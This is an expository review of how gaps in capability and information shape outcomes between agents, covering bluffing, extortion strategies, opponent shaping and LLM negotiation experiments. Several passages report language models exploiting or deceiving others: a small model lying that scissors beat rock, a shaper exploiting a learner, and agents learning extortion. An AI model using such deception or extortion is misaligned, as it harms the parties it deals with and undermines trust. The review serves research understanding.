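In the cases that matter here, only the row player knows which game they are playing. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn about the game only from the row player's moves.

A row player of depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. Under that assumption, top gains an average of 2 in game A and bottom gains 2/3, so the row player plays top. In game B it plays bottom for the same reason. A column player who ignored these moves would lose an average of 2 a round, whichever column it picked. But a column player of depth 0 uses the moves to identify the game and picks the column where the row player gains 0, which makes the row player's private information worthless.

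A row player of depth 1 anticipates this and bluffs. In game A it opens by playing bottom, the column player concludes that the game is B and picks left, and the row player gains 4 points. Alon and colleagues report an average gap of 7 points between the two players' rewards, close to the 8 points that a fully successful bluff produces in a round.

A column player of depth 2 expects the bluff. When it sees the row player choose bottom, it infers that the game is really A and picks right, so the row player loses 2. The row player attributes these surprising replies to chance and keeps bluffing.

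| Row player's depth | Column player's depth | Row player's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 when the bluff works |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |

The row player has the same private information in all three cases. In the last case, it would have done better without that information, since a row player who knows nothing about the game can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0.

A more careful row player could protect itself without any extra depth. Before the first round, it could privately choose at random between playing the honest move throughout, with probability 3/4, and playing the bluff throughout, with probability 1/4. A column player who knows these probabilities and sees top in every round can conclude only that the game is A with probability 3/4. It then loses an average of 3 a round by playing left, or 1 by playing middle or right. The row player therefore gains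 an average of at least 1 a round against any opponent, however deep. The simulated agents don't find this plan because each assumes its opponent is exactly one level below it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Even an agent that cannot understand a deception may notice that its opponent's behaviour doesn't match what it expects. Alon and colleagues give the example of a parasite that gets into an ant colony by looking like an ant, but eats instead of working. Their defence builds on this idea and applies two tests to each type of opponent on the agent's list.

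One test checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a supposedly random sender who keeps making the same low offer stands out. The other test compares the receiver's total earnings with those in the simulations. The total of twelve random offers averages 6 and is below 3 well under 1% of the time.

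If a type fails either test, the agent rules it out permanently. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops predicting its opponent and switches to a protective policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers, which costs both sides money. In the row-and-column game, it chooses the move with the best worst case.

A deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows the threat is real. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and include enough generous ones to keep the receiver's earnings plausible. In one version of the simulation, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

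A smaller gap doesn't always mean the receiver earns more. Its average earnings against deeper senders ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round, depending on the strictness of the tests and the sender's minimum share. In some settings, it earned less than half of what it earned with no defence. A sender that insisted on keeping half the money would deal with the receiver only when the tests were lenient.

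The defence worked better in the row-and-column game. A row player of depth 1 noticed that its opponent wasn't behaving like an agent of depth 0 and went back to the honest move. The column player of depth 2 then did best by picking the column that pays 0. This eliminated the row player's loss of 2 a round, but the row player still didn't earn the 1 a round that the lottery would have guaranteed.

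Strict tests also cause false alarms. A truly random sender sometimes produces an odd-looking sequence, and the receiver then refuses all of that sender's remaining offers. The receiver loses about 0.5 a round for no benefit, because refusals don't change how a random sender behaves. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and the combination that worked best against one kind of sender did not work best against the others.

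A deeper agent that knows how the tests work can also predict what would set off an alarm and stay just short of it. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The defence still helps, because a sender has to give up some of its gains to look random. But Alon and colleagues warn that a deceiver could behave generously until the last moment and then betray the other agent.

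### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player with a fixed strategy can also exploit another player's learning without a detailed model of how that player thinks. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how to do this when two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. With the standard payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

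An *extortion strategy* ensures that one player's average winnings above 1 are a fixed multiple of the other's. Suppose the extortioner wants three times as much as her victim. She needs to remember only the last round, and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Her chance of cooperating next | Change from last round | Her payoff above 1, minus three times his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
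| She cooperated, he defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The changes in the third column count cooperation in the last round as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game they must average out to zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column must also average out to zero, because each number in it is 26 times the change beside it. Her average winnings above 1 are therefore three times his, whatever he does. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, a tool from matrix algebra.

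The victim can still affect how much they both earn:

| How often he cooperates | Her average score | His average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If the victim tries to raise his own score, he will end up cooperating all the time, which benefits the extortioner much more than him. Press and Dyson simulated victims that changed their strategies in small steps towards higher scores. With a multiple of 5 instead of 3, the victims ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. A longer memory doesn't help the victim either. Press and Dyson prove that for any strategy with a longer memory, some shorter-memory strategy leads to the same scores.

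If the victim understands that the extortioner has chosen her strategy and could choose another, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Compared with full cooperation, refusing lowers his payoff by 0.91 a round and hers by 2.73. They are then playing an ultimatum game, in which she proposes an unfair division and he accepts or refuses. If he refuses, she may reduce the multiple, perhaps to 1, which would be fair.

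Refusing works only if she is paying attention. Press and Dyson imagine that she sets her strategy and goes to lunch. Even a victim who understood the strategy perfectly, or a far more capable player in his place, would then do best by cooperating and taking 1.91. By the replacement test for bargaining position, he now loses because she committed first. Capability matters before the commitment, because a player has to know that such strategies exist to choose one.

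It is also unclear whether this victim is exploited. He is exploited only if he and another simple learner would have learned to cooperate. Two simple learners often end up defecting against each other and earning 1 each, so he might do worse with one of them than with the extortioner.

Extortion has limits as a general strategy. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other forever and get 1 each. *The Art of War*, a paper on how strategies spread through populations, reports Adami and Hintze's finding that strategies like Press and Dyson's are generally unstable under evolution but can be effective if players can identify their opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind.

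### Language models that shape what others learn

*Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 method called LOLA, which gives an agent an explicit model of its opponent's learning. M-FOS, a 2022 method, does not use such a model.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reported the first test of shaping with language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters. The ordinary learner adjusted its parameters after every game of 20 rounds to increase its own score. The shaper adjusted its parameters only after a series of five games, so it could learn how its moves in one game affected the other player's behaviour in the next. It also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the series.

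The researchers tested three competitive games. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, but both suffer badly if neither swerves. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Press and Dyson's, except that a lone defector gets 4.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
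|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated much less, then held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation slowly. The learner scored 0.10, compared with 1.00 against an equal, which is a clear case of exploitation. This was worse for the learner than Press and Dyson's extortion, which never leaves a player with less than 1 on average. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, and its prompt included the payoffs, so it didn't lack information.

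Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra observations explained its success by giving an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current game. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies hardly changed. In chicken, the better-informed learner won 2.60 to 1.38, but it lost 3.00 to 1.00 when its opponent started with different habits. So extra observations alone were not enough. But the learner's counts restarted with each game, while the shaper's continued through the series, so the two differed in information as well as training.

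Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners usually settled for hares and earned 1.30 each on average, but with a shaper both earned 3.96. All these results come from one small model that chose between two moves with a single word or letter, and they may not carry over to larger models that can talk.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) let two agents talk and gave the smaller one the advantage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to divide coins with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that stayed fixed and used little reasoning. In each round, the agents drew rock, paper or scissors, and the coins were worth ten times as much to the winner as to the loser. The agents then exchanged messages, and each asked for a share of the coins.

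After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, GPT-OSS. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted such claims, even though it could have rejected them without knowing anything more about the game. A less capable agent can therefore exploit a generally stronger one if it has many chances to adapt and the stronger one cannot change.

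Piche and colleagues also trained agents to resist this with a method called Advantage Alignment. During training, the method encourages an agent to help the other side when the agent's own recent results have been good, and to hurt the other side when those results have been bad. Agents trained to maximise the combined score of both sides earned 17.5 a round against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0, and 41.6 each when they played each other. A fresh learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it.

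Unlike Alon and colleagues' defence, this one doesn't require the agent to recognise a deeper opponent, because the agent responds to how the opponent treats it. The defence is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed.

Agents can also adapt without changing their parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against many different opponents in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. These agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. The researchers then froze one agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each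 pushed the other into cooperating more.

Other researchers improve a language model's play by organising its reasoning about opponents. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiator that models its opponent from past behaviour, tests several moves against that model and chooses the best. This extra computation improved its results over repeated negotiations. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent start from a baseline strategy and adjust it based on its beliefs about the opponent's habits. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the agent earned up to 127.6% more than other language-model agents, and across the games tested it generated up to 90% less text. Good modelling therefore doesn't always take more computation. It doesn't guarantee good play either, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) points to gaps between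 what models observe and what they believe, and between what they believe and what they do.

### Giving the weaker agent a full description

One-sided modelling can look like an information asymmetry, because one agent knows how the other works, and sometimes it is nothing more. An attacker with a copy of the victim's program can test messages on it in private, and could lose this advantage without the copy. The deeper agents in Alon and colleagues' simulations also know their opponents' decision rules, and would do worse if they had those rules wrong. We can apply the disclosure test by giving the weaker agent the same kind of knowledge about the stronger one.

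Suppose the receiver in the ultimatum game gets the sender's complete program, which uses a model of the receiver to simulate the remaining rounds. If the receiver can run the program, it can predict the sender's offers and plan its replies. It has then in effect become a deeper agent, and the sender's model of it is out of date. If the receiver lacks the time or memory to run the program, having it is of little use.

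Part of the receiver's loss comes from missing information. If it learned that the sender wasn't random, it would go back to refusing low offers. But it would still mistake the sender for one of the two simple greedy types, and the sender could plan around that mistake too.

Even an agent that can predict its opponent perfectly may be unable to work out the best reply. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, study a player who faces a learner with a very simple rule, *multiplicative weights*. The learner gives each action *b* a weight of

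exp(η × the total payoff *b* would have earned so far)

and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. The number η determines how quickly it adapts. The player knows the rule, η and both sides' payoffs, so it can calculate how the learner will respond to any sequence of moves.

Assos and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal sequence of moves in every such game, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. The shortfall from the optimal payoff grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't become negligible in a long game. The proof builds games in which a nearly optimal sequence of moves would give a nearly shortest route in a version of the travelling salesman problem.

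The theorem is about the hardest games, and many practical ones are easier. For example, efficient methods exist when each side has only two actions. Assos and colleagues also cite work on repeated auctions, where a seller can take essentially the whole gain from trade from a buyer who learns by rules like this one, which is more than the seller could get from a strategic buyer. So a full description of a simple learner can be enough to exploit it in some markets, but in other games a player with that description still cannot compute what to do.

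Disclosure can also make both sides worse off. Weis and colleagues repeated their training, but at the start of each game they gave the agents a simple opponent's exact strategy, or a label if the opponent was another learning agent. These agents ended up defecting against each other, while those that had to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues explain that the informed agents never had to learn to adapt during a game, so they couldn't influence each other towards cooperation. However, the experiment changed what the agents knew throughout training, so it doesn't show what would happen if an already trained agent received a description of a stronger opponent.

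## How large a gap must be to matter, and when the weaker side gains

In Alon and colleagues' simulations, one extra level of modelling was enough to win. Game theorists who measured ability by memory found that a much larger gap can give the stronger player almost no advantage. They also found games in which the weaker player comes out ahead because the stronger one adapts to it.

### Strategies as small machines

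These theorists describe a strategy as a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, lists its parts: a set of states, a starting state, a move for each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the other player's move. *Tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It needs two states:

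| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |

The machine's only memory of the game is its current state. Tit for tat can react to a defection in the last round, but not to the number of defections before it. If we change one entry in the table so that the machine keeps defecting when the other player cooperates, a single defection by the other player makes it defect for the rest of the game.

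A machine's size is its number of states. Some strategies are easy to describe, but no finite machine has enough states to play them. Rubinstein's example is to cooperate once, defect once, cooperate once, defect twice, and so on, with ever longer runs of defection. A machine playing this strategy would have to count without limit to track the length of each run.

### A thousand times larger and hardly better

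Suppose two players play matching pennies repeatedly, and the stronger player wins when the coins match. The weaker player has a machine with 1,000 states, and the stronger player has one with a million. Before the game, the weaker player tosses a coin 1,000 times and sets her machine to play the results in order, over and over.

After the first pass through the 1,000 coin tosses, the moves repeat, so an opponent that had stored them all would win every round. The larger machine cannot do this, because its million states can distinguish only a million different histories, about as many as 20 tosses can produce.

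Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that this kind of defence works unless the opponent's machine is exponentially larger. If the larger machine begins a pass in a state chosen without looking at the tosses, each guess has an even chance of being right, and the chance of at least 600 correct guesses out of 1,000 is less than 1 in 5 billion. The chance that it would do so well starting from any of its million states is therefore less than 1 in 5,000. Unless the weaker player's tosses are very unlucky, the larger machine wins fewer than 60% of the rounds in every pass, however long the game lasts.

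The theorem covers every two-player *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the smaller machine has *n* states and the larger one has Q(*n*). If ln Q(*n*)/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows, the average payoff approaches what perfect reasoners would get in a single round, which is 0 in matching pennies. Any polynomial Q(*n*), such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, meets this condition. Ben-Porath also shows that in two-player games where interests partly coincide, such a gap leaves the set of possible equilibrium payoffs almost unchanged.

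This is the best the weaker player can do, and only if she chooses her machine well. Ben-Porath suggests imagining a player of unlimited ability who has to act through a limited device. A badly chosen machine gives her no such protection. For example, one that alternates heads and tails loses every round to another machine with only two states.

### What an exponentially larger machine can do

A large enough machine can learn its opponent's moves by elimination. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes how this works in matching pennies. The larger machine guesses the sequence of moves that the smaller one will play for as long as the smaller one keeps losing, and plays the matching moves. If the larger machine loses a round, the guess was wrong, and it tries the next one.

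A two-state opponent that keeps losing can follow only six patterns:

- heads forever, or tails forever
- heads and tails alternating, starting with either
- heads once and then tails forever, or tails once and then heads forever

Makarov counts 128 two-state machines, but the larger machine only has to find the right pattern. The smaller machine may change state whenever it wins a round, so a pattern that was wrong earlier can become right. Makarov therefore includes many copies of each pattern in a shuffled order. He proves that some order defeats every opponent of the given size, meaning that the larger machine loses only a finite number of rounds and wins all the rest.

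He also shows why the winning machine must be so large. To win forever, it must end up in a loop of states that plays the same repeating sequence as its opponent. A two-state opponent can repeat heads, repeat tails, or alternate between them. The winner needs a separate loop for each sequence, which takes at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 states. By the same count, it needs at least 10 states against three-state opponents and 1,966 against ten-state opponents. The minimum roughly doubles with each state the opponent adds, so beating every 1,000-state machine takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits.

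There is no sudden jump at that size. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) studies opponents that choose their machine at random, like the player with the coin tosses. When *k* is large, a machine with 2.001^*k* states can predict almost every move of an opponent with *k* states, and a machine with 1.999^*k* states does nearly as well.

An exponential gap in states is much smaller when measured in memory. A computer needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to record which of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states it is in. The million-state machine needs 20 bits and the 1,000-state machine needs 10, so the player with a thousand times as many states had only twice the working memory. The stronger player needs enough memory to hold the weaker player's whole list of moves, and any phone has that much.

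Prediction also takes time. The player with the coin tosses uses only new tosses in the first 1,000 rounds, and nobody can predict those. According to Neyman and Spencer, *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) shows that a strong enough player can predict a *k*-state machine if the number of rounds grows faster than *k* log *k*. For 1,000 states, *k* log *k* is about 10,000, whereas two agents haggling over a purchase might exchange only ten offers.

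All of these results assume that the weaker player tosses her coins before the game starts. If her machine could toss a new coin in every round, it would need only a single state to break even on average against any opponent. In matching pennies, a supply of random numbers can therefore fully make up for a gap in ability. Random numbers help less in a game like poker, where a weak player may be unable to work out how often to make each move.

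### Blackmail by the weaker player

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, removed all limits on the stronger player, who faces a finite automaton in a game that never ends. His best plan is to experiment until he knows how the automaton responds, then play the best reply forever. Because the game is infinite, the experiments don't affect his average payoff, however long they take.

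The stronger player provably has a *dominant* strategy, one that is best against every machine the weaker player might have chosen. This result requires the machine to be *connected*, meaning it can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, one wrong experiment by the stronger player could trigger permanent punishment.

In zero-sum games, being predictable is purely a disadvantage for the weaker player. The stronger player can push her down to her *security level*, the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever he does. When he can predict her moves, this is the best payoff she could get if he knew each one in advance. In matching pennies it is −1, because he wins every round.

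It can be an advantage when both players want to avoid the same outcome, such as the crash in chicken. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses these payoffs, with the stronger player's listed first:

| | Weaker player swerves | Weaker player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player swerves | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Stronger player goes straight | 1, −2 | −10, −10 |

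Suppose the weaker player chooses a machine with one state, which always goes straight. The stronger player tries going straight and gets −10, then swerves and gets −2. Since nothing he does will change the machine, he swerves from then on, and the weaker player earns 1 each round. She could work this out before the game and choose the machine for that reason, which Gilboa and Samet call "blackmail".

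Now the stronger player is the one who gets only his security level, the −2 he can guarantee himself by swerving. If he and an equally able opponent would both have swerved, getting 0 each, then the weaker player has exploited him.

He would like to threaten to go straight until she changes her machine. If she believed the threat before choosing, she would swerve and accept −2. But once her machine is fixed, carrying out the threat would lower his payoff by 8 a round and gain him nothing. She knows that he learns and adapts, so she has no reason to believe him. More intelligence wouldn't help him, because his problem is that she has committed herself and he hasn't. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies put a learner under similar pressure.

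Blackmail isn't possible in a zero-sum game because no outcome is bad for both players. In chicken it is possible but risky. According to the forum post, if both players commit to going straight, both lose. With these payoffs, each gets −10 in every round. An agent that refuses to give way therefore does well against learners but very badly against copies of itself.

### When the stronger player has to compute efficiently

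Gilboa and Samet's stronger player may need an enormous number of rounds to learn his opponent's machine. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, asked what he can achieve when his computing time and the number of rounds can grow only polynomially with the size of that machine. In matching pennies, he can still learn to win every round. He learns something about the machine from each loss, and his opponent cannot punish him for experimenting, because whichever side of the coin she plays, one of his choices wins 1.

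In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small machine can use a password to resist a stronger opponent. It defects until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the game, the opponent earns at most 1 a round before finding the sequence and can earn 4 a round afterwards. A machine with 21 states can hide a sequence of 20 moves. However the opponent searches, at least one sequence of that length will not have come up in the first million rounds.

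Better reasoning doesn't help the more capable player because the machine gives no clues until he has played the whole sequence. Telling him the sequence would solve the problem, so under the disclosure test this is an information asymmetry in favour of the less capable player. A large capability gap therefore need not give the stronger side access to the weaker side's private facts.

Fortnow and Whang also let the weaker player use any efficient program, not just a finite automaton. In matching pennies, a computer program can still eventually beat all such opponents by ruling them out one at a time. For the prisoner's dilemma, they constructed an efficient program that punishes predictable opponents. It runs through all possible programs, checks whether each would have predicted one of the opponent's past moves, and defects for a long stretch when one succeeds. Any opponent that is a program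 will sometimes be predicted, and its average payoff will repeatedly fall to 2.5 or less, whereas a strategy that no computer could carry out would average 4.

### What carries over to AI agents

These results are hard to apply mainly because they assume infinite repetition. A stronger agent that needs 10,000 rounds to learn how its opponent behaves has no advantage in a ten-round negotiation, unless it can practise on a copy beforehand or meet the same model in many separate deals. A company whose agent negotiates with thousands of customers who all use the same model might come close to the repetition these results assume.

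Rubinstein points out that a player in these games cannot alter its machine during play, an assumption that fits some AI agents better than others. It is roughly true of a deployed model whose parameters stay the same, like the large model that Piche and colleagues' small model learned to exploit. But an owner can replace an agent or change its instructions. If the owner of an agent that always goes straight might replace it or change its instructions after a few crashes, the stronger side has a reason to hold out. Blackmail therefore works best when the other side believes nobody will correct the agent.

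Both players also know all the payoffs. The weaker player in chicken has to know that her opponent prefers swerving to crashing. If his payoffs were private, he could pretend not to mind a crash, and she might not dare to go straight. Agents in real negotiations usually have such private information, so capability and information asymmetries would jointly affect the outcome.

The number of states is a poor measure of a language model's ability. A model that can reread a long conversation can distinguish far more histories than these games require, but it is limited by how well it uses them. We can therefore learn little about current agents from the precise thresholds. The difference between zero-sum games and games like chicken is more likely to carry over, because it depends on whether a threat can hurt both sides, not on how we measure ability.

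### Knowing how large the gap is

Blackmail in chicken also depends on what the players know about each other's abilities. A player who goes straight because she wrongly believes her opponent will adapt gets −10. The size of a capability gap and what each side knows about it can therefore have separate effects.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model these effects in a race between two states to build a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a research capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. This stands for things like national income and military spending, so it is closer to resources than to reasoning ability. Each state then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance to *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

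e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0.

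Suppose both capabilities are public, the better performer always wins, and η is 0.9. A leader that is ahead by 0.45 can keep a safety level of 0.5 and still win. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.05, which makes winning worth less than 0.05. Losing to the leader is already worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to try. In general, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore zero when the lead is 0.9 or more, and 90% when it is 0.09.

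Disclosure therefore has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut corners to win. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and the same enmity, the formulas in the paper give these risks:

| What the states know | Risk of disaster when the better performer always wins |
|---|---|
| Neither capability, not even their own | 0% |
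| Only their own capability | 30% |
| Both capabilities | 38% |

The distribution of capabilities is the same in all three rows, so the differences in risk come entirely from what the states know. In less decisive races, publishing capabilities can reduce the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that for one set of values (μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9), public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. When a lead in performance is a weaker predictor of who will win, evenly matched states have less to gain from cutting corners. It is always at least as safe for states to know no one's capability as to know only their own, though a real state would rarely know so little about its own research.

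The gap itself also affects whether a laggard takes risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, a laggard with low capability uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of mistaken beliefs with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up, but in 1961 it learned that it was actually ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

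Their other cases fit the model less clearly. They say most countries stay out of the nuclear arms race because everyone can see how far behind those countries are. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers those countries civilian nuclear technology, and building a bomb would risk international retaliation. Either could be enough to keep a country out, whatever it knew about its rivals.

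## Negotiation experiments that vary ability or knowledge

Researchers have begun to test both asymmetries by having language models bargain with each other over bicycles, groceries, cars and supply contracts. Some experiments give one side a stronger model without changing what either side knows. Others use the same model on both sides but give one side more information.

Most of these experiments measure how the buyer and seller divide the *surplus*, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept as little as $1, the surplus is $1, and a price of $1.70 gives the seller 70% of it.

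### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

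Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know that the versions used different models. One all-Opus version was real, and people handed over the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

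Both models worked from the same interviews, so neither started with better facts. Each agent had private information about its owner, such as the lowest price they would accept, but models were assigned to owners at random. The table shows what changed when an owner had Opus instead of Haiku. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

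| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects are large relative to the market's median price of $12 and average of $20.05. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

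The price estimates assume that a seller's model has the same effect on every buyer. If so, a Haiku buyer pays $2.68 more to an Opus seller than to a Haiku seller, which counts as exploitation. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated difference of $2.45, probably because the two groups bought different items.

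People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see the results of all four markets while they answered, but their agents had bought and sold different things in each one, which makes a difference of a few dollars hard to spot.

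Instructions to the agents mattered less than the model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not significantly affect their chance of selling or the prices they paid. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

Anthropic notes that the experiment randomized who had which model, but not which deals took place. If Opus was also better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may overstate how much better it was at haggling.

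### GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran a larger set of experiments, with 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and a strong and a weak model each tested as buyer and as seller. The buyer is a retailer that knows whether demand for a product will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

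In 480 of the negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the weaker GPT-5-mini. Combined with earlier runs in which each model faced a copy of itself, they give the buyer's share of the surplus for every pairing:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

When GPT-5-mini negotiated with GPT-5.2 instead of another GPT-5-mini, its share fell by 6.7 percentage points as buyer (from 41.9% to 35.2%) and by 10.4 points as seller (from 58.1% to 47.7%). The stronger model therefore exploited the weaker one in both roles, even when GPT-5-mini was the buyer and had the private information about demand.

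GPT-5.2, the stronger model, earned more partly by holding out longer. Deals took an average of 2.46 rounds when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 2.03 rounds when GPT-5-mini was the seller. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 as a seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

None of this reduced the total gain from trade. Every mixed pair reached an agreement, and together they captured 96.8% of the largest possible joint profit, compared with 96.1% for pairs of identical models. Checking only for failed or wasteful deals would therefore not have revealed any problem.

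Very weak models also lose money when their opponent is no stronger than they are. When each of the nine models bargained with a copy of itself, the three weakest agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the three strongest never did. Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, although they knew more. Liang and Xu suggest that the buyer's calculation is harder, since a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell.

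### Strong models from different companies

A model's general strength is a poor guide to who wins when the two models come from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the top models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 1,440 negotiations. When bargaining with copies of themselves, all three had captured at least 98% of the possible joint profit, so they were about equally good at finding efficient contracts. They were not equally good at getting a large share:

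| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | About 60% | 27.3% |

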